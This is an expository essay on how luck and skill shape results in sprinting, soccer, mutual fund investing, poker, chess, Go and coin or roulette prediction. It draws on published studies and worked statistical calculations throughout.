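Sprinting should leave little room for luck, since the runners start together in identical lanes and are ranked by time. *Inequalities, chance and success in sport competitions*, co-written by Robert Frank, compared simulated tournaments with Olympic 100-metre results since 1968. The simulation matched the men's results best when each performance was weighted 4% luck and 96% talent, and the women's best when the weight for luck was 6%.

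The difference in luck's weight between men and women may not be real. If the weight were 6% for women, a woman's performances in successive races at the same Games would differ with a standard deviation of 0.024, where 1 is a run at world-record speed. The actual figure was about 0.013, almost the same as for men, which implies a weight of about 3% for both.

When luck has a weight of 4% in the simulation, it accounts for less than 1% of the variance across the whole population, from the slowest entrant to the champion. Olympic finalists are much closer in skill. The variation between a man's successive races implies random variation of a little under a tenth of a second per run, and in the 2016 final Usain Bolt finished only 0.12 seconds ahead of the runner in fourth place. If that gap were a true difference in skill, the slower man would beat the faster one about one time in six. This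 probably overstates the luck in a final, because men tend to run faster in later rounds, presumably after saving energy in the heats, and the estimate counts these planned changes of pace as luck.

National champions fall in between. The men's winning performances in 70 countries had a standard deviation of 0.017, and if those men are as variable as Olympic runners, luck's share among them is about a quarter. Luck's share rises with each stage of selection, although the noise stays the same. The study did not examine whether luck plays a larger part now than it did in 1968.

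### When competitors grow apart

European soccer has moved in the opposite direction from baseball. In *Football is becoming more predictable*, Maimone and Yasseri (2021) analysed about 88,000 matches in eleven European leagues over 26 years. They rated each team from the network of its earlier results and tested how well the ratings predicted its next match. The predictions became more accurate over the period, even though home advantage, which also makes results easier to predict, shrank. Maimone and Yasseri link the increase in accuracy to growing inequality between clubs.

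This is the reverse of the paradox, but it is consistent with the same arithmetic. Players may well have improved in every league, but the strongest clubs pulled away from the rest, so the spread of skill widened. Goals stayed rare, and there is no obvious reason for the random variation in matches to have grown as well. Luck's share of the results therefore fell. Money is a plausible cause of the wider spread, because a winning club earns more from prizes and television and can hire better players, who help it to win again. Unequal resources could have the same effect among AI developers.

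The stable coefficients for England and Spain between 2007 and 2016 don't rule out this trend, since they cover a much shorter period and only two of Europe's leagues. When Aoki and colleagues pooled several seasons as if they were a single tournament, skill's share grew in England and Spain, because the same clubs kept finishing near the top, but shrank in Brazil, because the top clubs changed from season to season.

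The sporting record therefore supports a conditional version of the paradox. In baseball, the narrowing of differences in skill is well documented, and luck's share of the variation in batting averages rose substantially between the early twentieth century and about the 1970s, then stopped rising. Other sports will not necessarily follow, because better training and recruitment narrow the gap only while weaker competitors also have access to them.

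## Has luck come to decide more in investing?

Investing should be a strong case for the paradox, because an investor can beat the market only at another investor's expense. All investors together own the whole market, so their average return before costs is the market's return. Passive investors, who buy a bit of everything through an index fund, also get that return. Active investors, who pick some shares and avoid others, make up the rest of the market, so their average must equal the market's return too. The economists Fama and French (2010) call this constraint "equilibrium accounting" in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*. If one active investor finishes $1 million ahead of the market, the other active investors together finish $1 million behind it. Fees and trading costs then put active investors as a group behind the market.

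In such a contest, skill helps investors only if they have more of it than their competitors. If every investor became twice as good at valuing companies, prices would be more accurate, but the average investor's return relative to the market would not improve.

### Ellis and the loser's game

Charles Ellis, the president of the consulting firm Greenwich Associates, argued in 1975 that professional investors had become too good to beat one another. His paper *The Loser's Game* contrasts games that players win through their achievements with games that they win by avoiding mistakes. He thought money management had changed from the first kind to the second over the previous ten years.

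Visible Investing's *Charlie Ellis On Playing "The Loser's Game"* (2007) repeats his main figure, that 85% of institutional investors had done worse over the decade than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Ellis said this was because institutions had become "the dominant feature of their own environment". They had once traded mostly against amateurs but now traded mostly against each other.

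The 85% figure is weaker evidence about skill than it looks, because costs alone could produce it. Suppose institutions' average returns over the decade, before costs, had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points a year around the market's return. If costs then took 1.5 points a year, 84% of institutions would trail the market, whether their returns differed because of skill or luck.

Mauboussin combined Ellis's argument with Gould's. In a passage that Advisor Perspectives quotes, he writes that as the number of skilled investors grew, "the variation in skill narrowed, and luck became more important". Testing this requires estimating how much of the difference between funds is due to luck. This is harder than in baseball, where luck's share can be calculated from the number of at bats.

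### Real funds and simulated ones

Fama and French simulated the results that luck alone would produce for 3,156 American share funds between 1984 and 2006. They first calculated each fund's alpha, which is its average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar exposure to the market, to small companies and to cheaply priced shares. They then subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns, which kept the ups and downs but made its alpha exactly zero, so any fund that did well in the simulations did so by luck. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew 273 months at random from the period, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every fund's alpha from those months.

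After fees, an alpha of zero means a manager has just enough skill to cover costs. Real funds did worse than these simulated funds at every rank below the top 2%. About 30% of real funds had a positive alpha, but Fama and French conclude that most of those were lucky. Funds around the 90th percentile beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year while they were in the sample. But after Fama and French adjusted for how precisely they could measure each fund's performance, about 90% of the simulations produced a stronger result at that rank.

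Before fees, the alphas of real funds were more spread out than those of the simulated funds in both directions, so some managers have skill and others do harm. True alphas with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year fit the results best, and the data rule out values much below 0.75% or above 1.75%. The average standard error of a single fund's measured alpha was far larger, at 3.4% a year. Squaring 1.25% and 3.4% to get variances puts luck's share of the variance in measured alphas at about 88%, even though the funds' records averaged more than nine years. Luck's share is lower for a fund with a long record and higher for a new one.

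Swedroe, in *Sorting Luck From Skill*, reports a similar estimate for results in a single year. Cornell, a finance researcher, analysed 1,034 funds that invest in large, cheaply priced companies and attributed about 92% of the variation in their results to noise, or luck.

Economists still disagree about how many funds are skilled. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, show that Fama and French's method can miss funds with large true alphas, while an earlier rival method finds skill where there is none. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, put 75.4% of funds in a group that just covers its costs. But when Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested their method on simulated funds, it wrongly put 65% of the funds with true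 alphas of plus or minus 2% in this group. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, found by both of the methods Harvey and Liu criticise that at least 95% of British managers failed to beat what luck would produce, even before fees.

### How long an edge takes to show

These disputes are hard to settle because a fund's record is short compared with the noise in it. If a fund's yearly return varies around its benchmark with a standard deviation of σ, then luck gives its average over T years a standard deviation of σ/√T, a formula that Cochrane uses to explain Fama and French's approach. This is the standard error of the average. By convention, a result counts as evidence of skill if it is at least two standard errors above zero, and a fund's expected result reaches that point when

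T = (2σ / edge)²

With σ at 6%, a fund with a true edge of 3% a year needs 16 years, and a fund with an edge of 1% needs 144. Even then, either fund will fail the test about half the time, because luck is as likely to lower its average as to raise it. The last column gives the years needed for about a five in six chance of passing.

| True edge per year | Years until the expected result passes | Years for a five in six chance of passing |
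|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16 | 36 |
| 2% | 36 | 81 |
| 1.25% | 92 | 207 |
| 1% | 144 | 324 |

An edge of 1.25% before fees would put a fund in about the top sixth of those Fama and French studied, but no manager works for the 92 years needed to detect such an edge. Some funds would also pass the test by luck, since about 70 of 3,156 funds with no edge would finish at least two standard errors above zero.

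Very large edges show up quickly. Swedroe (2014) reports in *Why Alpha's Getting More Elusive* that Peter Lynch's Magellan Fund returned 29% a year from 1977 through 1990, while the S&P 500 returned 14%. With noise of 6%, an edge of 15 points would pass the test within a year. Swedroe thinks the paradox of skill has made such records disappear. He cites a study by Sebastian and Attaluri in which the share of active funds with a statistically significant alpha fell from about 20% in the early 1990s to under 2% by 2011. Luck alone would produce at least that many if every fund only matched its benchmark.

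Another test is whether winners repeat. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money when funds track its indexes, publishes the results each year. Its *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* for the end of 2025, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, followed the 334 funds investing in large companies that were in the top half in 2021. Only 15 of them (4.5%) stayed in the top half in each of the next four years, fewer than the 21 or so (6.25%) expected by chance. But of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with 25% expected by chance.

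Ganti and colleagues take the five-year figure as evidence that success is mostly luck, but their tables include patterns that independent coin tosses would not produce. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% were in the top quarter for 2023–2025, compared with only 6% of those that started in the top quarter. This is probably because funds with similar holdings rise and fall together. For example, a hundred funds that prefer fast-growing companies might all be at the bottom in one period and at the top in the next. If so, hundreds of funds provide only a few independent tests, and neither the 4.5% nor the 49% is much evidence about skill.

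### Have funds' results converged?

Funds now seem to differ less than they did, by two measures. Swedroe shows that the spread of large American funds' returns relative to the market declined over five decades. Advisor Perspectives reports that Mauboussin also cites research that found a steady decline. *Alpha and the .400 Hitter* (2020), a CFA Institute essay by the investment adviser Krisna Patel, applies Gould's argument to tracking error, which measures how far a fund's returns stray from its benchmark. Tracking error has tended to fall since 2003 for large-company funds.

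Narrower differences in skill cannot explain much of this decline unless skill once varied far more than it does now. If luck accounts for 92% of the variance in yearly results, removing every remaining difference in skill would reduce the standard deviation of those results by only 4%. If narrower differences in skill alone had cut the standard deviation by a quarter, skill must once have accounted for nearly half of the variance. Funds would then have kept similar rankings from year to year, and picking a good manager would have been easy. Most of the decline more likely came from a fall in noise.

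Managers can make their results less noisy by holding portfolios closer to the index, a practice called closet indexing. Patel suspects that this explains part of the fall in tracking error. A manager who moves half of a portfolio into the index halves both the fund's edge and its noise. Results across such funds converge, but luck's share stays the same. Investors lose because they usually pay the full fee for half the edge. Hitters have no similar way to make their batting averages less random, so convergence in baseball is much better evidence for the paradox of skill.

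The market also affects how much funds' results can differ. Mauboussin and Callahan found that funds' alphas varied more in years when individual shares' returns varied more. In 2019, for example, the better-performing half of about a thousand large American companies returned 52.2% on average and the other half 8.5%. A gap that wide lets both skilled and lucky stock-pickers stand out, which neither could do if all shares returned about the same.

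However, both this relationship and the downward trend are loose. Cambridge Associates' *US Mid to Large Cap Manager Performance 2017* (2018) reports that in 2017 the returns of individual shares were closer together than in any other year since 2000, but managers' results relative to the market were further apart than at any time since 2009.

### More skill without better results

Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, tried to measure skill separately from the competition that funds face. They define a fund's skill as the return above its benchmark, before fees, that it would earn on its first dollar if there were no other active funds. Using data on 3,126 American funds from 1979 to 2011, they estimated that a given fund's results got worse as the active fund industry grew relative to the stock market. This is presumably because funds that want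 the same underpriced share drive up its price by buying it.

Each rise of one percentage point in the industry's share of the market lowered a typical fund's return by about 0.4% a year. The share rose by about 14 points between 1979 and 2011, and by the end that growth was lowering returns by almost 6% a year. Yet the average fund's return before fees showed no trend. If existing funds were doing worse while the average held steady, the new funds must have been better than the ones they joined. Funds up to three years old did outperform funds more than ten years old, by 0.9% a year before fees.

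By this measure, the best direct one available, average skill rose from 0.24% a month in 1979 to 0.42% in 2011. Skill at the 90th percentile rose from 0.98% to 1.23%, while at the 10th percentile it hardly changed. Average skill therefore rose, as the paradox predicts, but the spread widened. Some of the widening may be noise, because the percentiles come from estimates for individual funds and short records give extreme estimates, but there is no sign that the spread narrowed.

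The results fit a different explanation, that more skilled managers are competing for a limited supply of mispriced shares. An athlete who improves can drop in the ranking if rivals improve more, but still performs better than before. A fund manager who improves can also earn less, because rivals may have already taken the opportunities. This competition lowers returns for everyone, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between funds or increase luck's share of the differences in their results.

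### Money follows skill

The flow of money between funds can completely hide differences in skill. In a model Berk and Green published in 2004, each manager has a lasting ability to beat the market, but costs rise as the fund grows. Investors send money to the better managers until they can expect no higher return from those managers than from an index fund (Alpha Architect, 2019).

Suppose one manager can make $10 million a year from finding mispriced shares and another can make $2 million, and both charge a 1% annual fee. The first fund will attract money until it holds $1 billion and the second until it holds $200 million, when each manager's gains just cover the fees. Investors in both funds can then expect to match the market, so luck accounts for all of the difference in their returns, even though the gap in skill between the managers hasn't narrowed.

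Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions. It implies that investors in active funds should break even after costs, but they estimate that those investors lost between 0.8% and 1.0% a year relative to passive portfolios. The model also implies that all active managers beat the market before costs, which is impossible for active investors as a whole under equilibrium accounting. Mutual funds could beat the market at the expense of active investors outside the funds, but Fama and French found that the funds' combined return before fees was close to the market's. The evidence that a fund's own growth harms its results is uncertain too. After correcting for biases, Pástor and colleagues found a negative effect too small to distinguish from zero. Chicago Booth's *Why Active Managers Have Trouble Keeping Up with the Pack* puts the effect at 0.02% a year for an extra $100 million.

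Berk's later work with Jules van Binsbergen avoids the problem by measuring skill in dollars. They multiply a fund's return above its benchmark, before fees, by the amount it manages. Stanford GSB illustrates the difference with Lynch's record at Magellan. In his first five years, he beat the market by 2% a month on about $40 million, which is worth $800,000 a month. In his last five, he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but by the end the fund held more than $10 billion, on which 0.2% is worth over $20 million a month. The dollar measure therefore shows his skill increasing even though his percentage returns fell.

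Berk and van Binsbergen (2015), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, found that the average fund gained about $3.2 million a year in this way, and that large differences between funds lasted as long as ten years. Better funds also collected more in fees, so investors seem to recognise skill. The average gain is hard to reconcile with Fama and French, whose average fund held $648 million. A gain of $3.2 million would be about 0.5% of that a year, but they found that funds' combined return before fees was within about 0.2% of the benchmark's. Differences in benchmarks and samples may account for this. The lasting differences between funds matter more here, because they would be very unlikely to persist for ten years if managers had become nearly equal.

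### Why the rewards of research cannot vanish

Competition cannot remove all mispricing. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that if prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research. Investors would stop paying for it, and prices would then no longer reflect the information. Enough mispricing must therefore remain to repay the cost of finding it.

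Suppose research costs each fund $1 million a year, and the funds that do it share equally $50 million a year in gains from trading mispriced shares. If thirty funds do research, each earns well over its costs and more will enter, while if eighty do, each loses money and some will leave. The number settles at about fifty, where each fund earns just enough to cover its research. This holds whether people or rival AI models do the research.

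The argument implies that research must earn some minimum reward on average, but not that researchers must differ in skill. All fifty funds in the example could be equally skilled. Luck would then determine their ranking, although each would earn more before research costs than an investor who did no research. Their gains would come from less informed investors. In a story retold by Hedge Fund Alpha, the businessman Jim Rutt was working hard to improve at poker when his uncle advised him to spend the time "finding weak games" instead. If weaker investors switch to index funds, as many have, the professionals who remain have to profit at each other's expense.

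It is well established that luck accounts for most of the differences in fund returns. There is much less evidence that its share has grown because managers have become more alike. The best evidence is that large, statistically clear edges like Lynch's have declined, but crowding and the growth of successful funds could also have caused that. Closet indexing may explain part of the convergence in returns, and competition for limited opportunities explains why better managers have not produced better results. Researchers who have tried to measure skill itself, in dollars or after allowing for the size of the industry, have found large differences between managers.

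## What decides a game when both sides play almost perfectly?

Skill is easier to measure against perfection in games than in investing, because a game's rules determine what perfect play is. Nobody can say what a perfect investor would have bought, so it is hard to tell how close the best fund managers are to a limit. Programmers have calculated perfect play for a few games, and in some others the best players now come close to it with the help of computers. Players who all play perfectly no longer differ in skill, so what decides their games depends on the rules, especially whether they include chance.

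If a game has no dice or shuffled cards and both players can see everything, perfect play always leads to the same result. The proof works backwards from the end. Every final position is a win, a loss or a draw. One move earlier, the player to move picks the best final position available, so the result of that earlier position is also known. Repeating this step back to the start gives a single result that neither player can improve on against a perfect opponent. In checkers the result is a draw, as Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved by computer in 2007. In Connect Four, whoever moves first can always win.

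Backgammon players can also see the whole board, but they do not know what the next roll of the dice will be. Perfect play means making the best move for each roll, and two players who always do so will each win about half of their games. In poker, the deal is random and some cards are hidden.

| Game | Chance in the rules | Result between two perfect players |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player poker | The deal | Even in the long run, but luck decides any one match |
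| Backgammon | The dice | Even in the long run, but luck decides any one match |
| Checkers | None | Always a draw |
| Chess | None | Probably always a draw, though nobody has proved it |
| Connect Four | None | The first player always wins |
| Go, with the usual scoring | None | The same colour always wins |

When both sides play almost perfectly, luck can decide the game, it can end in a draw, or the side with the better position can win. Luck can decide it only if the game has randomness built in.

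### Perfect play with hidden cards

Perfect play is harder to define in poker, because the best move depends on what the opponent would do with each possible hand. Suppose Ann and Ben reach the last round of betting with $100 in the pot, and Ann bets $100. Ben's hand beats only a bluff. Calling costs him $100 if her hand is good and wins him $200 if she is bluffing. If a third of Ann's bets are bluffs, calling gains him nothing on average (1/3 × $200 − 2/3 × $100 = 0), the same as folding. If she bluffed more often, he could profit by always calling, and if she bluffed less often, he could always fold and her good hands would earn less.

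An **equilibrium strategy** balances every decision in this way. It has to bluff unpredictably, or an opponent would learn when to call. In a two-player game where one player wins what the other loses, anyone who follows such a strategy will at least break even on average, provided the players take turns as dealer. If both follow one, neither can lose on average, so both break even. This guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players.

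*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presented a nearly perfect strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. The program repeatedly played against itself. For each action available at a decision, it kept a running total of "regret", the amount it would have gained by taking that action instead, and it then chose actions with higher totals more often. The game has 319 trillion decision points, and the calculation ran on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days.

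The researchers then calculated that a perfect opponent who exploited every remaining flaw could win just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the compulsory bet that sets the stakes. Poker players usually measure an edge in big blinds won per hundred hands (bb/100), so this edge is about 0.1 bb/100.

Luck can easily outweigh an edge that small, since the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Bowling and colleagues imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years without a mistake. After those 61 million hands, that player would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of being behind. They therefore call the game "essentially" solved.

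If two players both used this strategy, only the cards would decide who won. After 10,000 hands, one player's winnings from the other would have a standard deviation of 500 big blinds (5 × √10,000), so in about a third of matches one player would be more than 500 big blinds ahead. A lead of 500 is a win rate of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, which would look like an impressive edge.

The dealer also has an advantage, winning an average of 8.8 to 9.0 big blinds per 100 hands when both sides play perfectly. The players cancel this out by taking turns as dealer.

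Poker without fixed bet sizes is far larger. *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) puts the two-player no-limit game at more than 10^160 decision points. Programs have beaten professionals at it by margins too large to be luck, but they could do that without playing perfectly.

### How much skill shows in human poker

Most human players are far enough from perfect for skill to affect their results. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, studied the 57 tournaments of the 2010 World Series of Poker, which had about 32,500 entrants. They classed 720 entrants as highly skilled, using only rankings and results from before the series. Those players made a profit of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%.

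Much of the gap came from a single tournament. The Main Event, whose winner received almost $9 million, paid the skilled players $13.6 million on $5.7 million in fees. Prizes rise steeply towards first place, so a few good finishes probably account for most of those winnings. Without the Main Event, the skilled players made 9.8% and the others lost 13.8%. Even with it included, the 311 past winners of World Series events, who were counted as skilled, lost 14.3%. That is almost as much as the unskilled players lost, which suggests that winning one tournament is weak evidence of skill.

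Levitt and Miles also paired skilled and unskilled players who had entered the same tournament, and the skilled player finished ahead 54.9% of the time. Baseball teams that had reached the previous season's playoffs won 55.7% of their games against teams that had not, so a whole poker tournament seems about as predictable as one baseball game. The comparison is rough because the records show finishing positions only for players who won prize money, about a tenth of the field, so each pair had to include at least one of them.

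*Beyond Chance?* tested whether online poker players who win keep winning. The study ranked players by their results over six months, adjusting for how uncertain those results were, and followed them for another six. Of the top tenth who kept playing, 20.7% finished in the top tenth again, about twice what chance would produce, and 5.4% fell to the bottom tenth. In the second period, the top tenth won 6.2 big blinds per hundred hands before the site's commission. The commission averaged about 6.6 across all the play in the sample, so at that rate two perfect players, who would break even against each other before commission, would both lose money over time.

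To find out when skill outweighs chance, the study compared random samples of hands from the best and worst 1% of players. It counted skill as dominant once the better group was ahead in 75% of comparisons, as would happen if skill decided half of them and a coin toss decided the rest. This took about 1,500 hands, or about 6,500 when the comparison was between the best and worst 10%.

The same data contain a sign of the paradox of skill. *Beyond Chance?* measured how well a player's results over one set of hands predicted the next set of equal length. For sets of 1,000 hands, an extra 1 bb/100 in the first predicted only about 0.07 more in the second, which implies a luck share of about 93%. With sets ten times as long, luck's share should have fallen to about 59%, but it was still about 85% among the players with enough hands to measure it. The most likely explanation is that these frequent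 players differ in skill only about half as much as the larger group. Losing players tend to quit, as the authors point out, so those who remain are more alike.

Stakes may select players in a similar way. In *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker*, Lambrecht (2020) rated online players in two-player tournaments on the Elo scale used in chess. In a fast format, the standard deviation of ratings was 5.4 points when the entry fee was $3.50 and 4.8 points when it was $60. Lambrecht suggests that people at higher stakes may play closer to optimally. The difference is small, though, and format matters much more. At the $3.50 level, the standard deviation was 22.9 points in slower tournaments that gave players three times as many chips.

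### Comparing poker with chess

When a game's ratings are widely spread, the stronger player usually wins. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler used this spread to compare games in a study of more than four million online matches, described in Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020). The standard deviation of ratings was over 170 points in chess but no more than 30 in poker and in skat, a German card game. The last column shows how often a player one standard deviation better than the opponent should win at each spread, counting a draw as half a win.

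| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Better player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Over 170 | At least 73% |
| Chess with every other game decided by a coin toss | 45 | 56% |
| Poker and skat | At most 30 | At most 54% |

The economists created the coin-toss version of chess as a benchmark for a game that is half luck. Poker and skat have a narrower spread than this benchmark, so the economists conclude that luck matters more than skill in both, at least in a single match. A poker player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent has roughly a 75% chance of winning more than that opponent over about a hundred matches. They also found that Go involves even more skill than chess.

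Like Jerdee and Newman's depth of competition, these figures depend on the players as well as the game. If both players were perfect, skill would not decide the result in poker or chess. The comparison cannot show what would decide it instead, and the two games are opposites in that respect.

### How many hands an edge takes to show

In poker the cards stay random however well people play, so a smaller edge takes much longer to detect. A reasonable round figure for the noise in no-limit hold'em is a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per hundred hands. (The simulations in *Beyond Chance?* imply about 85.) The test for an edge is the same as for investment funds, except that the threshold is the more exact 1.96 standard errors instead of two. A player's expected result reaches it when

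hands = 100 × (1.96 × noise / edge)²

For an edge of 5 bb/100, that gives 100 × (1.96 × 100 / 5)², or about 154,000 hands. The last column shows how long this takes at one table that deals 70 hands an hour.

| Edge (bb/100) | Hands needed | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38,000 | 550 |
| 5 | 154,000 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 960,000 | 13,700 |
| 1 | 3.8 million | 55,000 |

Detecting an edge of 1 bb/100 takes 25 times as many hands as detecting an edge of 5. At full-time play, that means more than 25 years instead of about one, and even then a player has only an even chance of passing the test. People can shorten the wait by playing several tables at once, and programs, including language models, could play millions of hands without taking years. But the number of hands needed still grows without limit as the players' skills converge, and no number is enough if both play perfectly.

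### Chess without mistakes

In chess, better play also makes the game less random. Assuming that perfect play leads to a draw, a game has a winner only if someone makes a mistake that turns a drawn position into a lost one. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that proper play by both sides should end in a draw. In his 1886 title match, 75% of the games had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes the change to modern players making far fewer mistakes.

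More draws also make match scores vary less by chance. If two equal players draw half of their games, the score of a 100-game match has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If they draw 98% of them, it falls to 0.7 points, and if they never make a serious mistake, every match ends 50–50. In poker, luck remains even between perfect players, who still win and lose hundreds of big blinds.

Correspondence chess is probably the closest people have come to perfect play on both sides. Players have days to think about each move and are allowed to use chess programs. Wins have become steadily rarer in the world championship finals run by the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF). Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. The champion won six of 16 games in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and three of 16 in its *World Championship 29 Final*. In the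 30th final, only 9 of the 136 games had a winner, and the other 93% were draws.

Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with just two more wins than losses. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), he says strong events now regularly end without a single win. In one game from the final, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a pawn one square. He believed he could force it forward another square, but that would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty. He tried another plan, but the game still ended in a draw.

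The few wins that remain often come from accidents. Edwards admits that one of his came from a clerical error. According to a forum discussion, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, nobody in the championship final won or lost more than two games except the player who came last, and an engine judged the final positions in a couple of that player's losses to be even. He may have stopped playing for reasons unrelated to chess.

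The 33rd final had 55 draws and apparently no wins by late November 2023, according to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a thread on a computer-chess forum (Jouni, 2023). A month later there were nine wins, after Aleksandr Dronov, the champion of the 29th final, had died with games unfinished.

Near-perfect play makes almost every game a draw, but luck can still decide a championship. When one win is enough to take the title, a mistake in copying out a move matters as much as months of analysis. Luck may then account for a very large share of the differences in players' results, even though those differences are tiny. If nobody makes such a mistake, the players finish level and the organisers need a tie-break.

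### Why organisers choose unbalanced openings

The leading competition for engines has moved in the other direction. In the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), two programs play 100 games. The table shows the results of Stockfish, the dominant engine, in selected finals, as reported in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Final ended | Opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Stockfish's losses |
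|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | February 2019 | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 16 | October 2019 | AllieStein | 14 | 81 | 5 |
| 20 | February 2021 | Leela Chess Zero | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| 23 | November 2022 | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| 25 | October 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 27 | January 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 |
| 28 | September 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 |
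| 29 | April 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

Draws fell by more than half in seven years while the engines kept improving. The most likely reason is that the engines do not choose their own openings. According to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), Jeroen Noomen selected the opening moves for that final, and the engines had almost no freedom to vary them. From the normal starting position, a strong engine can play several slightly inferior moves and still draw. If the imposed moves leave one side close to winning, a slight inaccuracy by either engine can change the result, so small differences in skill show up in the results again.

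To keep this fair, the engines play each opening twice and swap sides, so many wins cancel out. In Season 29, Stockfish won 41 games and lost 23. If it won the return game after every loss, 46 of the 64 games with a winner cancelled out, and the other 18 account for its margin of 59 to 41. If an opening is too biased, the favoured side wins both games and the pair doesn't help separate the engines. Chessdom reports that the engine Obsidian had more of these cancelled pairs than any other engine in its division, and might have won more often with less biased openings.

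The method seems to identify the better engine. Stockfish has won twelve seasons in a row, which would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of happening if each title were a coin toss. Its rivals are close enough in strength to draw many games against it, but a long match of paired games reduces the noise enough to reveal a slight, consistent advantage.

Correspondence players have begun to copy the idea. In the discussion *ICCF tries to value draws* (Jouni, 2025), members describe a new high-level tournament with openings like TCEC's, and one entrant expects 99% of the games to have a winner. If the players are nearly perfect, though, most of those wins will go to whoever has the better side of the opening.

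### Go and the advantage of moving first

In Go, the rules would decide the winner between perfect players. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation points, commonly 6.5 or 7.5, and the half point prevents a draw. Nobody has solved the game on a full-sized board, but if perfect play would leave Black exactly seven points ahead before compensation, Black would win every perfect game with compensation of 6.5 and White would win every one with 7.5. That one-point difference would hardly matter between amateurs.

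Luck could still decide a single game between two perfect Go players, but only before the first move, when players usually draw lots for colours. If they played a second game with the colours reversed, each would win one.

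## Can greater intelligence remove the randomness?

Much of what competitors call chance is random only to people who lack some piece of information. Even perfect poker players do not know which card comes next, but the order of the deck is already fixed, and a cheat who had marked the cards would know the next one. If more capable competitors can get such information, their contests become less random, and luck need not decide the result even when they are nearly equal.

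*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual names for the two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is **epistemic** (from the Greek word for knowledge) if more knowledge would remove it, and **aleatoric** (from the Latin word for dice) if it would remain. In a contest, **irreducible noise** is randomness that no competitor can remove by knowing more or thinking better.

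### One coin toss, several observers

A tossed coin obeys Newton's laws. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) describe the toss as a deterministic process that looks random because of small differences in how people launch the coin. In their experiment, 48 people tossed coins 350,757 times, and the coins landed on the side that started face up 50.8% of the time. Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery had predicted about 51% in 2007, based on how a tossed coin wobbles. Results for individual people ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%.

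Anyone who sees the starting side therefore has a slight edge. Betting a dollar on that side at even odds for each of a thousand tosses would gain about $15 on average, with a standard deviation of about $32. A fast camera and computer could predict the result much more accurately, since Scientific American's *Scientists Destroy Illusion That Coin Toss Flips Are 50–50* explains that mechanics determines the whole flight from the moment of launch. Someone who controls the launch does not need to predict the result. The three mathematicians built a machine that could make the coin land heads every time, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009).

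So the uncertainty in the same toss can be aleatoric for one observer and epistemic for another. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the line between the two depends on the apparatus available. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and calls the line "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, accept this for dice but not for everything. In standard quantum mechanics, the moment when a radioactive atom decays is random by physical law, so no better model could predict it.

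In a contest, the information also has to arrive in time to be useful. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets and pays 35 to 1 on a single number, so a random bet loses 2.7% on average. But casinos traditionally accept bets while the ball is still rolling, and Small and Tse showed how to exploit this in *Predicting the outcome of roulette* (2012). The ball slows at a fairly steady rate and, on a level wheel, always leaves the rim at the same speed. Someone who times a few turns of the ball and the wheel can therefore estimate when the ball will drop and which part of the wheel will be underneath. The ball then bounces unpredictably, so the forecast is rough.

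Small and Tse still calculated an expected return of at least 18%. At payout odds of 35 to 1, that requires picking the right pocket about once in 30 spins instead of once in 37. The bettor would be wrong almost 97% of the time, so removing a small part of the randomness is enough to turn a losing game into a profitable one. If the casino stopped taking bets before the spin, the bettor would have to predict the croupier's movements instead, and the edge would probably disappear.

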